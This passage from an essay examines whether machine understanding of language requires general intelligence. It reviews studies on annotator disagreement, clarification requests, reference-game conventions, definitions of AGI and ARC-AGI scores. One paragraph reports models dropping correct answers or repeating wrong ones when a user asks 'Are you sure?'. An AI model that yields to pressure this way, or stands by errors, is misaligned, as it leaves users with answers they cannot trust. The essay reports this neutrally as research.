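The best models agreed with the coders about as well as the coders agreed with one another, and the weaker ones fell somewhat short. Part of the drop on ambiguous texts was inevitable, because when a text divides people evenly, nobody can agree with a randomly chosen person more than half the time. The last two rows are more informative because they compare models only with other models. A pair of models was about three times as likely to disagree on a text that had divided the coders as on one that had not. If the models had relied on shortcuts unrelated to meaning, there would be less reason to expect them to disagree on the texts that people find hard.

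Nakamura and his co-authors also rewrote a vague codebook for a question about an adversary's domestic politics, adding clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Alpha among the coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and alpha between the coders and several of the models reached 0.54 to 0.64. Two of the weaker models did worse with the longer instructions.

The result also depends on which people the models are compared with. The researchers recruited 165 online workers to label 20 texts each, and the models consistently agreed with the three coders more than these workers did.

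The coders had no training or practice on these tasks, so a professional team would probably have agreed more and set a higher standard. In several of the studies almost all the answers were no, and with only a hundred texts, changing one label can then shift alpha a great deal. The researchers wrote the codebooks with help from GPT-5.5, one of the models they tested, although their main findings held for three studies that had original codebooks. In the study of emotive rhetoric, the coders agreed no more than chance, so random labels would have matched theirs as well as they matched one another's, and the seven studies with more agreement are therefore better evidence.

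Even so, these results count against step 4 as it stands. Neither the coders nor the models had a fixed table of meanings, yet the models came close to the level of agreement among the coders. Medium-sized models did about as well as the largest ones. A defender of the argument can fairly say that a codebook accounts for much of this agreement, since it tells everyone what to look for, and that people in ordinary conversation don't have one.

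### Predicting how people will divide

Agreement has a more basic flaw as a standard. Suppose that 100 people read "Some of the guests left early", and 60 say it means that others stayed while 40 say it doesn't. Two readers picked at random agree with probability

0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52.

A model that always answers yes agrees with 60 per cent of the readers. It beats the readers at agreeing with readers, yet nothing in its answers reveals that 40 of them understood the sentence differently. This happens whenever people are divided but not evenly. If a share p gives the majority answer, always giving that answer beats human agreement by

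p − [p² + (1 − p)²] = (1 − p)(2p − 1),

which is positive for any p between a half and 1. A model that answered yes 60 per cent of the time would agree with readers only 52 per cent of the time, but it would represent them better.

In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) asked models with 8 to 671 billion parameters to estimate what share of people would answer yes to a question about a text. The texts were online posts that several people had judged for hate speech or emotion, and chatbot answers that people had compared for helpfulness. Asking for the share directly worked much better than asking a model the same question ten times and counting its answers.

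The models' estimates were still poor. One test used only texts on which between a third and a half of the annotators had gone against the majority, so the true shares all lay between a third and two-thirds. Averaged over models of different sizes, the estimates were wrong by 19 to 29 percentage points, depending on the task and the method. A program that always answered "50 per cent" would have been wrong by at most 17 points. The comparison is a little harsh, since the models weren't told that every text was divisive and the same program would do badly on ordinary texts.

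Some of the training that makes models better at mathematics seems to make them worse at this. Developers now often train models by rewarding answers that a program can check. On the divisive texts, models trained this way beat related models without that training in only 18 per cent of comparisons. Reasoning for longer rarely helped them, although writing out their reasoning usually helped the other models. The researchers read 40 cases in which a model of each kind disagreed. They found that the one trained on checkable answers usually concentrated on the labelling guidelines, as if everyone would apply them in the same way, while the other was more likely to consider that readers have different backgrounds.

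Two much smaller networks that the researchers trained on thousands of people's labels often did better than the large models. On a random sample of texts, the better network's predictions of which texts would divide people correlated with actual disagreement at 0.29 to 0.55 on four of the five tasks, compared with 0.18 to 0.46 for the best large models. It failed completely on the fifth task, which was about people's preferences between chatbot answers. The small networks can't hold a conversation, so their advantage came from information about how these particular people label things rather than from greater general ability.

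Research on emotions supports the same conclusion. Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, used 2,000 Reddit comments, each labeled by three to five people using 28 categories. A sarcastic comment might strike one reader as amused, another as annoyed and a third as neutral. The researchers collected 40 answers per comment from each of four models and compared the spread of answers with the spread of human labels, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The models scored between 0.45 and 0.59. A small network trained on the same collection of comments scored 0.30.

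The models' uncertainty about a comment also correlated only weakly with the annotators', at 0.20 to 0.24, against 0.47 for the small network. The models did best on emotions that people tend to name outright, such as gratitude and love, and worst on ones that depend on context, such as approval and realization. Three to five labels give only a rough idea of how a larger group would divide, so even a perfect predictor would not have scored 0. But this can't fully explain the models' scores, which were between 0.31 and 0.56 even on comments where all the annotators had chosen the same emotion.

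All four models were small or inexpensive. In November 2026, Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, tested newer ones, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. They asked for a probability for each possible label and compared these probabilities with people's votes, using the same kind of scale. For news sentences that people had sorted into fact, opinion or a mixture, the probabilities scored 0.13 to 0.16, while the models' single most likely labels scored 0.26 to 0.30. For hate speech the improvement was smaller. A hedged answer will often look closer to a divided vote simply because it is hedged. But among sentences that a model labelled as fact, those to which it gave a higher probability generally had more human votes for fact as well, and the same was true of opinion. So the models had some information about the division that their one-word answers hid. (These scores aren't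 comparable with those for emotions, where there were 28 categories to choose from.)

A model might also learn how one particular person reads. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, studied four annotators who judged whether one sentence followed from another and explained each answer. Given a single answer and explanation, a classifier identified which annotator had written it just under 60 per cent of the time. Given the average of 50 by the same person, it was right 96 per cent of the time, so the annotators evidently had stable habits. A language model given 50 examples of someone's work imitated that person poorly and inconsistently, but further training on the person's past answers worked better, even with models of 3 or 4 billion parameters.

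Step 4 is stronger here than it was for agreement, because models capture the majority's reading better than the division among readers. But none of these studies asked people to predict the divisions, and people may not be good at it either. The participants in the research on animals and politicians weren't. Until someone gives people and models the same prediction task, nobody can say that the models fall below the human range. The success of the small networks also suggests that the models lack data about readers, which is different from lacking general intelligence.

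### Noticing a misunderstanding

People don't usually need to predict how everyone will understand a remark, because they can check with the person they are talking to. Linguists call fixing a problem of speaking, hearing or understanding "repair", and *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) cites a survey of twelve languages in which somebody stopped to do it about once every 1.4 minutes.

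People do not always clear up ambiguity before they act. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (Madge, Purver and Poesio, 2025) examined 100 typed conversations from the video game Minecraft, in which an "architect" tells a "builder" how to arrange coloured blocks. Experts had marked 16 ambiguous references to places or objects, and the human builders asked about none of them. They preferred to build something and then ask "like that?" When one architect wanted "the same thing on the other side", the builder went ahead and later had to redo a lot of work. At the same point in the conversation, a language model asked whether the blocks should form a mirror image.

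The best model, Llama 3.3, asked a relevant question about five of the 16 references. Its instructions told it to ask whenever anything might be unclear, so the result shows that it could find the ambiguity, but not that it would have asked unprompted. The models never checked their work with "like that?", and they were less likely than people to ask about uncertainties in the task itself. All of them were small or old by current standards.

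*Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß, 2026) tested five models on about 2,500 arithmetic problems that had an answer and 2,600 that didn't. The models solved 85 to 98 per cent of the problems with an answer but responded appropriately to only 18 to 45 per cent of those without one. They often mentioned the difficulty and then gave a number anyway. The instruction to give a final answer in a box may have encouraged this.

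The researchers then challenged the answers, either by asking "Are you sure?" or by suggesting 36, which was always wrong. GPT-4o kept more than 99 per cent of its correct answers to the ordinary problems, but repeated its wrong answers more than 70 per cent of the time. A version of DeepSeek-R1 corrected most of its mistakes on the ordinary problems but abandoned between 31 and 43 per cent of its correct answers. Someone who asks "Are you sure?" wants the answer checked, and simply repeating it or giving it up does little to help. The study had no human participants, though, and people who expect every problem to have an answer might also invent one.

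Final accuracy can hide such differences. Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, gave models ambiguous requests and let them ask several questions before answering. Models with similar final accuracy differed considerably in how efficiently they reached it and in whether they stopped asking once the user's meaning was clear.

### Agreeing on what to call things

People who talk repeatedly about something with no obvious name soon invent one. Psychologists study this with a game in which one player describes a tangram, a figure made of simple geometric shapes, and the other picks it out. "The one that looks like an amber-orange colored dinosaur" becomes "the dinosaur". This is a small example of the negotiation that Rapaport thinks makes communication possible.

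In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) had pairs of players take turns describing ten figures to each other, five times each. Some pairs were two people, some were two copies of GPT-5 and some were one of each.

| Pair | Correct at first | Correct at the end | Words per description at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 56 |
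| One person and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% | about 30 |

Two copies of GPT-5 ended up more accurate than two people, so it could evidently do the task, but it did much worse with a human partner. People mostly used comparisons such as "the ice skater", while GPT-5 tended to list shapes and angles. When it described figures to a person, it was no more likely to reuse a description that had worked than one that had failed.

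The researchers then told GPT-5 to use short comparisons and to shorten them as the game went on. Its descriptions became as brief as people's, and 59 per cent of its partners thought it was human. The mixed pairs became slightly more accurate but still did much worse than pairs of people. Copying the style of human conversation was not enough to produce shared terms.

Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, may have found part of the reason. In a similar game, pairs of GPT-5 succeeded 95 per cent of the time, against nearly 100 per cent for people, but used about 130 words per round, compared with 21 for people. The researchers also compared speakers from different pairs who were describing the same figure at about the same stage of the game. Human partners shared more words than people from different pairs did, because each pair had settled on its own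 names. With GPT-5, the overlap was just as high between speakers who had never played together. Two copies of a model use the same words because they are the same model, and a human partner doesn't have that advantage. This can't be the full explanation, since the copies in the game run by Jones and his colleagues misunderstood each other nearly half the time at first and then improved.

The results were worse still when the players could talk freely. In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) asked pairs to put 12 pictures of baskets in order four times, with one partner describing the baskets to the other. Pairs of people improved from 80 to over 90 per cent accuracy, and one pair came to call a basket the "scary rodent". When GPT-5.2 described the baskets to a person, accuracy began at 85 per cent and fell by about 15 points a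 round. Some people tried asking questions and then gave up. When GPT-5.2 chose the pictures, it often asked for confirmation whether or not there was any doubt.

Some of these errors were failures to keep track rather than to understand, as when GPT-5.2 sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order in later rounds. The researchers had also turned its reasoning off so that it would reply quickly. When they gave two copies more time to reason, accuracy in the final round was 92 to 100 per cent, compared with 77 per cent without reasoning. However, they ran these versions only once or twice and didn't try them with people.

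A more specialized model has done better with human partners. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 12 billion parameters by having it play description games with another model. It produced several descriptions of each picture, and the training favoured the shortest one that the other model understood. When it later described photographs to people, its messages became 41 per cent shorter over the game while its success rate rose by about 15 per cent. With tangrams, messages became 29 per cent shorter and success rose by 27 per cent. Rewarding success alone made the messages longer, and rewarding brevity alone made them hard to understand.

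This suggests that ordinary chatbots don't settle on short names partly because nothing in their training penalizes long messages. People have a reason to keep messages short because talking takes effort. The game was easy, with only four pictures to choose from, and the model never had to interpret a name its partner had invented. But the skill may carry over to other games. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) describes training on natural human conversations that made models better at forming shared terms in a game they had not practised.

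The mixed pairs are the best evidence for the improved version of step 4, in which the difficulty is negotiating meaning rather than lacking a fixed table. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 could write fluently about almost anything, but they did worse than a stranger at agreeing with someone on what to call a basket. None of these experiments used the leading models of late 2026, so the gap may have narrowed since. The argument also requires that only a general intelligence could have the missing skill. The comparison is evidence against this, because a small model with the right training made progress with people where much more general models had failed. A defender can rightly reply that naming four pictures is much less open-ended than settling what two people mean by "fairness", and nobody has yet shown a specialized system doing anything as open-ended as that.

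## Whether "until general intelligence exists" can be tested

When Vator asked Peter Norvig in 2009 how old semantic technology was, he said it had no single mental age, because it was far beyond people in some areas and behind a three-year-old in others.

AGI raises the same problem. Anyone who says that no computer will match human understanding until AGI exists treats AGI as an event with a date. If machines acquire some abilities years before others, that date depends on which abilities count and how good a machine has to be at them.

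Proposed definitions of AGI differ widely. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists several, including one that requires an AI to perform all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) mentions reports that OpenAI and Microsoft considered defining it as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. By that standard, a machine could understand everything anyone said to it and still not be AGI if it couldn't generate that much profit.

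### Ways to measure generality

The most common definition of AGI is an informal one, a machine that can do most, or almost all, of the cognitive tasks that people can do. Nobody has an agreed list of those tasks. Even with a list of 100 tasks and a pass mark of 90, a machine could fail ten tasks about conversation and still count as AGI. That is unlikely in practice, since people explain most tasks in words, but AGI in this sense doesn't strictly guarantee an understanding of language.

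Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI*, replaced the single threshold with a scale. They rate how well a system performs separately from how broad it is. "Emerging" systems are about as good as an unskilled person. "Competent" ones reach the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" ones the 90th and "Virtuoso" ones the 99th, while "Superhuman" ones outperform everybody. A general system has to reach a given level across most tasks, and a narrow one only in its own field. AlphaGo, which beat the best human players of the board game Go, is therefore a narrow Virtuoso system. According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), the general systems of about 2024 had reached only the lowest level, Emerging AGI.

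This scale gives AGI five possible dates, and the argument about meaning leaves open which one applies. The scale also treats breadth as all or nothing. As *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to this and proposed five levels of breadth too, based on how many tasks a system has mastered and how varied they are. Morris and her colleagues count only what a system can do, not how it does it. A computer that ran Searle's Chinese room program well enough, and did everything else equally well, would qualify as Superhuman AGI. Their scale can therefore help to test claims about functional understanding but not about intrinsic meaning.

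Hendrycks and his colleagues define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. They list ten broad abilities, taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from about a century of statistics about which mental abilities go together in people. Each ability counts for 10 per cent of the score, and a system that scores 100 per cent is AGI. Gary Marcus, who compared language models to parlour tricks, is one of the 33 researchers behind the definition.

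| Ability (10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

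GPT-5 got full marks for reading and writing and none for storing new memories. The memory tests include questions about a conversation the system had the day before. In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores for only GPT-5 and one other model.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that adding the scores into one total lets an exceptional ability hide the complete absence of another. Multiplying them instead would give GPT-5 a total of zero. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) asks whether a system that can't retain anything new between sessions is generally intelligent, however fast it is. Hendrycks and his colleagues largely agree. They warn that a system that scored 90 per cent overall but zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting all ten scores.

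They also admit that 100 per cent represents someone who has mastered everything on the list, not just someone with a college degree. The list includes calculus and judging which of two notes is higher. Many people who understand every conversation they hear would fall short of AGI by this measure. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which proposes another list of abilities, says that existing measures lack solid comparisons with human performance. Without them, nobody knows how far below 100 per cent a typical adult would score.

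François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI tests, emphasizes learning over existing skills. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, defines AGI as the ability to learn anything people can learn, just as efficiently as they do. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 are sets of visual puzzles that the test-taker hasn't seen before. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, is a set of turn-based games with no instructions. The player has to try things, work out the rules, guess the goal and reach it. People can solve all the games.

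### The claim that AGI is already here

In 2023 Norvig himself, writing with Blaise Agüera y Arcas in Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, argued that AI had already achieved the key property of generality. They compared the language models of the time to ENIAC, a 1945 computer. It was slow and unreliable by later standards, but unlike earlier machines, it could be programmed for almost any purpose. On this view, a system can be general and still be bad at many things.

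In a February 2026 essay in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields include philosophy, linguistics and machine learning, made the stronger claim that language models have general intelligence if individual people do. According to Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, they began by removing requirements that people don't meet. They argued that AGI needn't be free of mistakes or good at everything, since no person is, and that it needn't work the way a brain does.

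They then described three tiers of evidence. The lowest is conversation good enough to pass a Turing test. The next is expert work, such as gold-medal performance at an olympiad and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. They held that the best models had reached both. The highest is revolutionary discovery, which they did not require because few people achieve it. Even that tier no longer looks out of reach. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) mentions the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, that Levent Alpöge produced working with Claude.

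Philosophers replied the same day in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. Daniel Story pointed out that the essay defines AGI by what humans can do, but later dismisses the demand for a body as a bias in favour of humans. If human abilities are the standard, it is hard to see why moving about and handling things should not count. A defender of the essay could answer that AGI only has to perform "almost all" cognitive tasks, but then somebody has to decide which ones a machine may skip.

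Will Conner thought that general intelligence might require the ability to form and pursue new goals in unfamiliar situations. The essay argues that it doesn't, using the example of the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that answers accurately but only when asked. Conner found this reply much too quick, and it does little to show that the oracle would be generally intelligent. But an oracle that answered every question accurately would have to understand the questions, at least in the functional sense. If general intelligence does require forming and pursuing new goals, the oracle would have understanding without general intelligence.

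Tim Maudlin made a more basic objection, that good answers don't prove intelligence, because a lookup table like Block's could give them. He also argued that where an answer came from is legitimate evidence. A glance is enough to identify an apple at a grocer's, but not if many people are working hard to make imitation apples. This is a good reason to examine how models work as well as what they write. But it doesn't help decide whether understanding requires AGI, because it raises the standard of evidence for both.

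Kenny Easwaran questioned the essay's explicit assumption that people have general intelligence. Alan Turing showed that a single machine can carry out any computation that any other computing machine can, but Easwaran doubted that Turing would have applied this idea of universality to intelligence. Perhaps nothing has general intelligence, and people simply have a large and useful collection of abilities. If so, step 2 of the argument, which says that only a general intelligence can have the knowledge that understanding requires, would be false, because people understand one another.

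Some critics think the essay asks an unhelpful question. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects to the essay's shift from "general intelligence" to "AGI", but considers the question the bigger problem. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) compares families of definitions and shows that the same systems can pass under one and fail under another. The models of 2025 fail under the Hendrycks definition, for example, because it requires them to match an educated adult in every ability, not just most.

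### Very different scores from one model

Elisa Freschi, another commenter at Daily Nous, objected that children learn to talk from far less language than a model needs. The *Nature* essay had already answered that a chess master who takes ten years to learn is as good as one who takes one. That answer is fair if AGI is defined by what a system can do, but it fails under Chollet's definition, which measures intelligence by how efficiently a system learns.

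In the spring of 2026, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored below 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. In July, ARC Prize gave GPT-5.6 a score of 7.78 per cent. The low score puzzled OpenAI because the strongest version of that model had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics.

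OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the problem to memory. With the official set-up, no leading model had got past the first level of one of the games. OpenAI turned on two settings, one that kept the model's reasoning between moves and another that condensed long histories, and the same model solved all six levels.

Newer models do much better, but their scores still depend heavily on the set-up. The standard set-up lets a model keep any notes it writes. The alternative is an adapter that also preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next. The table gives the ARC-AGI-3 scores that ARC Prize and Faisal had reported by early December 2026.

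| Model | Standard set-up | With the adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The standard set-up is better for comparing models from different companies, but the adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, since people don't forget their reasoning after every move. Efficiency is no longer an obvious weakness either. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of the levels. But counting actions leaves out the model's training data. Freschi could reply that a child reaches her first puzzle with much less preparation, and the definition doesn't specify when to start counting.

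These results don't fit well into either the narrow or the general category. AlphaGo was easy to classify as narrow because it could only play Go. GPT-5.6 is harder to classify because it could discuss almost any subject and prove new theorems, yet it struggled with puzzle games that ordinary people finish.

Hendrycks and his colleagues suspect that some of the apparent breadth is an illusion. They use the term "capability contortions" for cases where a model uses a strength to cover a weakness. A model that can't store memories may reread a project's whole history for each question, and one that recalls facts unreliably may search the web. They argue that such workarounds are inefficient and fail on work that lasts for days or weeks. This resembles the charge that language software relies on tricks, but using a workaround doesn't necessarily show a lack of understanding, since someone who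 checks a diary before answering can still understand the question.

Norvig's description fitted GPT-5 closely in 2025. The model scored full marks in mathematics, including calculus, but zero for remembering what had happened the day before, which most three-year-olds can do to some extent. The description fits later models less well, since they have caught up with people on ARC-AGI-3 when they can keep their reasoning. They score lower when they can't, which suggests that memory is still a weak point, but nobody has published the ten Hendrycks scores for them. ARC Prize is designing ARC-AGI-4 to test whether systems can come up with genuinely new ideas, and plans to release it in early 2027.

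### What follows for "until"

Under some definitions, such as Landgrebe and Smith's, any computer that masters language counts as AGI. The claim is then true whatever happens, so it can't be used to predict what the next translation program or chatbot will be able to do.

Including language among several requirements does not have this effect. Under the Hendrycks definition, a system needs full marks for reading and writing to reach 100 per cent, but it could get those marks, score nothing on the other nine abilities and total 10 per cent. This might be impossible in practice because reading depends on the other abilities, but the definition allows it.

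Testing whether understanding meaning depends on general intelligence requires finding a system that has some abilities but lacks others. GPT-5 is one example. It got full marks for reading and writing, and also for common sense and working out what other people know, which are the parts of general knowledge and reasoning that matter most in conversation. It scored zero for storing memories and for visual reasoning. GPT-5.5 is another example. It chose the right dictionary sense for 95.6 per cent of words but scored below 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3.

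Both cases have weaknesses. GPT-5.5 might have scored higher on the games if it had been able to keep its reasoning. The Hendrycks tests of language are also fairly easy. In one sample question, the system reads a document and then gives the warranty period of a battery. In another, it judges whether the shopper with the mouldy crisps is likely to know about the mould, and models that get this right can still fail to use it when they predict what she will do. GPT-5 was also much worse than people at settling on names for shapes with a human partner, so its reading score doesn't prove that it understands conversation at a human level.

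Neither model is a specialist. GPT-5 scored 9 out of 10 for general knowledge and 7 out of 10 for reasoning about new problems. Its scores are evidence that a system can read well without lasting memory or good visual reasoning, but not that it can without wide knowledge or flexible thinking. Hendrycks and his colleagues stress that the ten abilities they measure depend heavily on one another. Following a film, for instance, takes vision, hearing and working memory.

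David Duffy, also commenting at Daily Nous, likened language models to people with neurological conditions such as Korsakoff's syndrome, which can leave someone unable to form lasting new memories. He did not think that such a condition stops a person from being generally intelligent. Someone with severe amnesia can often still follow a conversation, which suggests that understanding a sentence doesn't require forming a lasting memory of it. But those people learned their language before they lost the ability to form memories. They may also miss what a friend means by a remark about last month's quarrel, since understanding someone they have known for years depends more on memory than understanding a stranger does.

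The forecast is easier to state. Let U be the date on which a machine first understands language as well as people do, and G the date on which AGI first exists. The forecast says that

G ≤ U.

The forecast fails if computers match human understanding of meaning before AGI exists, and holds if the two arrive together. A stricter definition of AGI makes its arrival later, so the forecast is more likely to fail. This is awkward for many sceptics, because the further they say current models are from AGI, the longer they have to maintain that no machine understands people.

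| What counts as AGI | Had it arrived by early December 2026? | What follows for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level understanding of language, by itself | Only if some machine has that understanding | True by definition, but empty |
| Emerging AGI, in the scale of Morris and colleagues | Yes, by about 2024 | Holds unless an earlier model already understood |
| Ordinary competence at almost all cognitive tasks, as in the *Nature* essay | Yes, according to the essay | Holds if understanding came at the same time or later |
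| Full marks for all ten abilities of Hendrycks and colleagues | No published score is above 57% | Fails if GPT-5 already understood as well as people do |
| Learning any human skill as efficiently as people, as ARC Prize defines it | Disputed, despite top scores on ARC-AGI-3 | Fails if the models of spring 2026 already understood |
| Beating the smartest people at every cognitive skill | No | Fails once a machine understands as well as an ordinary person but still loses to an expert at something |

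The *Nature* essay comes closest to giving understanding and AGI the same date. It says that people judge one another's understanding from behaviour, conversation and problem solving, and it uses the same kinds of evidence to argue that models have general intelligence. A model that met this standard would count as understanding and as AGI at the same time. The forecast would hold, but that would be weak evidence that understanding depends on general intelligence, because the same kind of training may have improved both.

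Supporters of the forecast can change the standard for U, the date when computers match human understanding, as well as for G, the date when general intelligence exists. When a model passes a reading test, they can reply that real understanding also requires a grasp of irony, shared memories, or a body. Each added requirement makes U later and so keeps the forecast from being refuted. Any of these requirements may be reasonable, but the forecast is testable only if its supporters choose their standards for both dates before they see the results.
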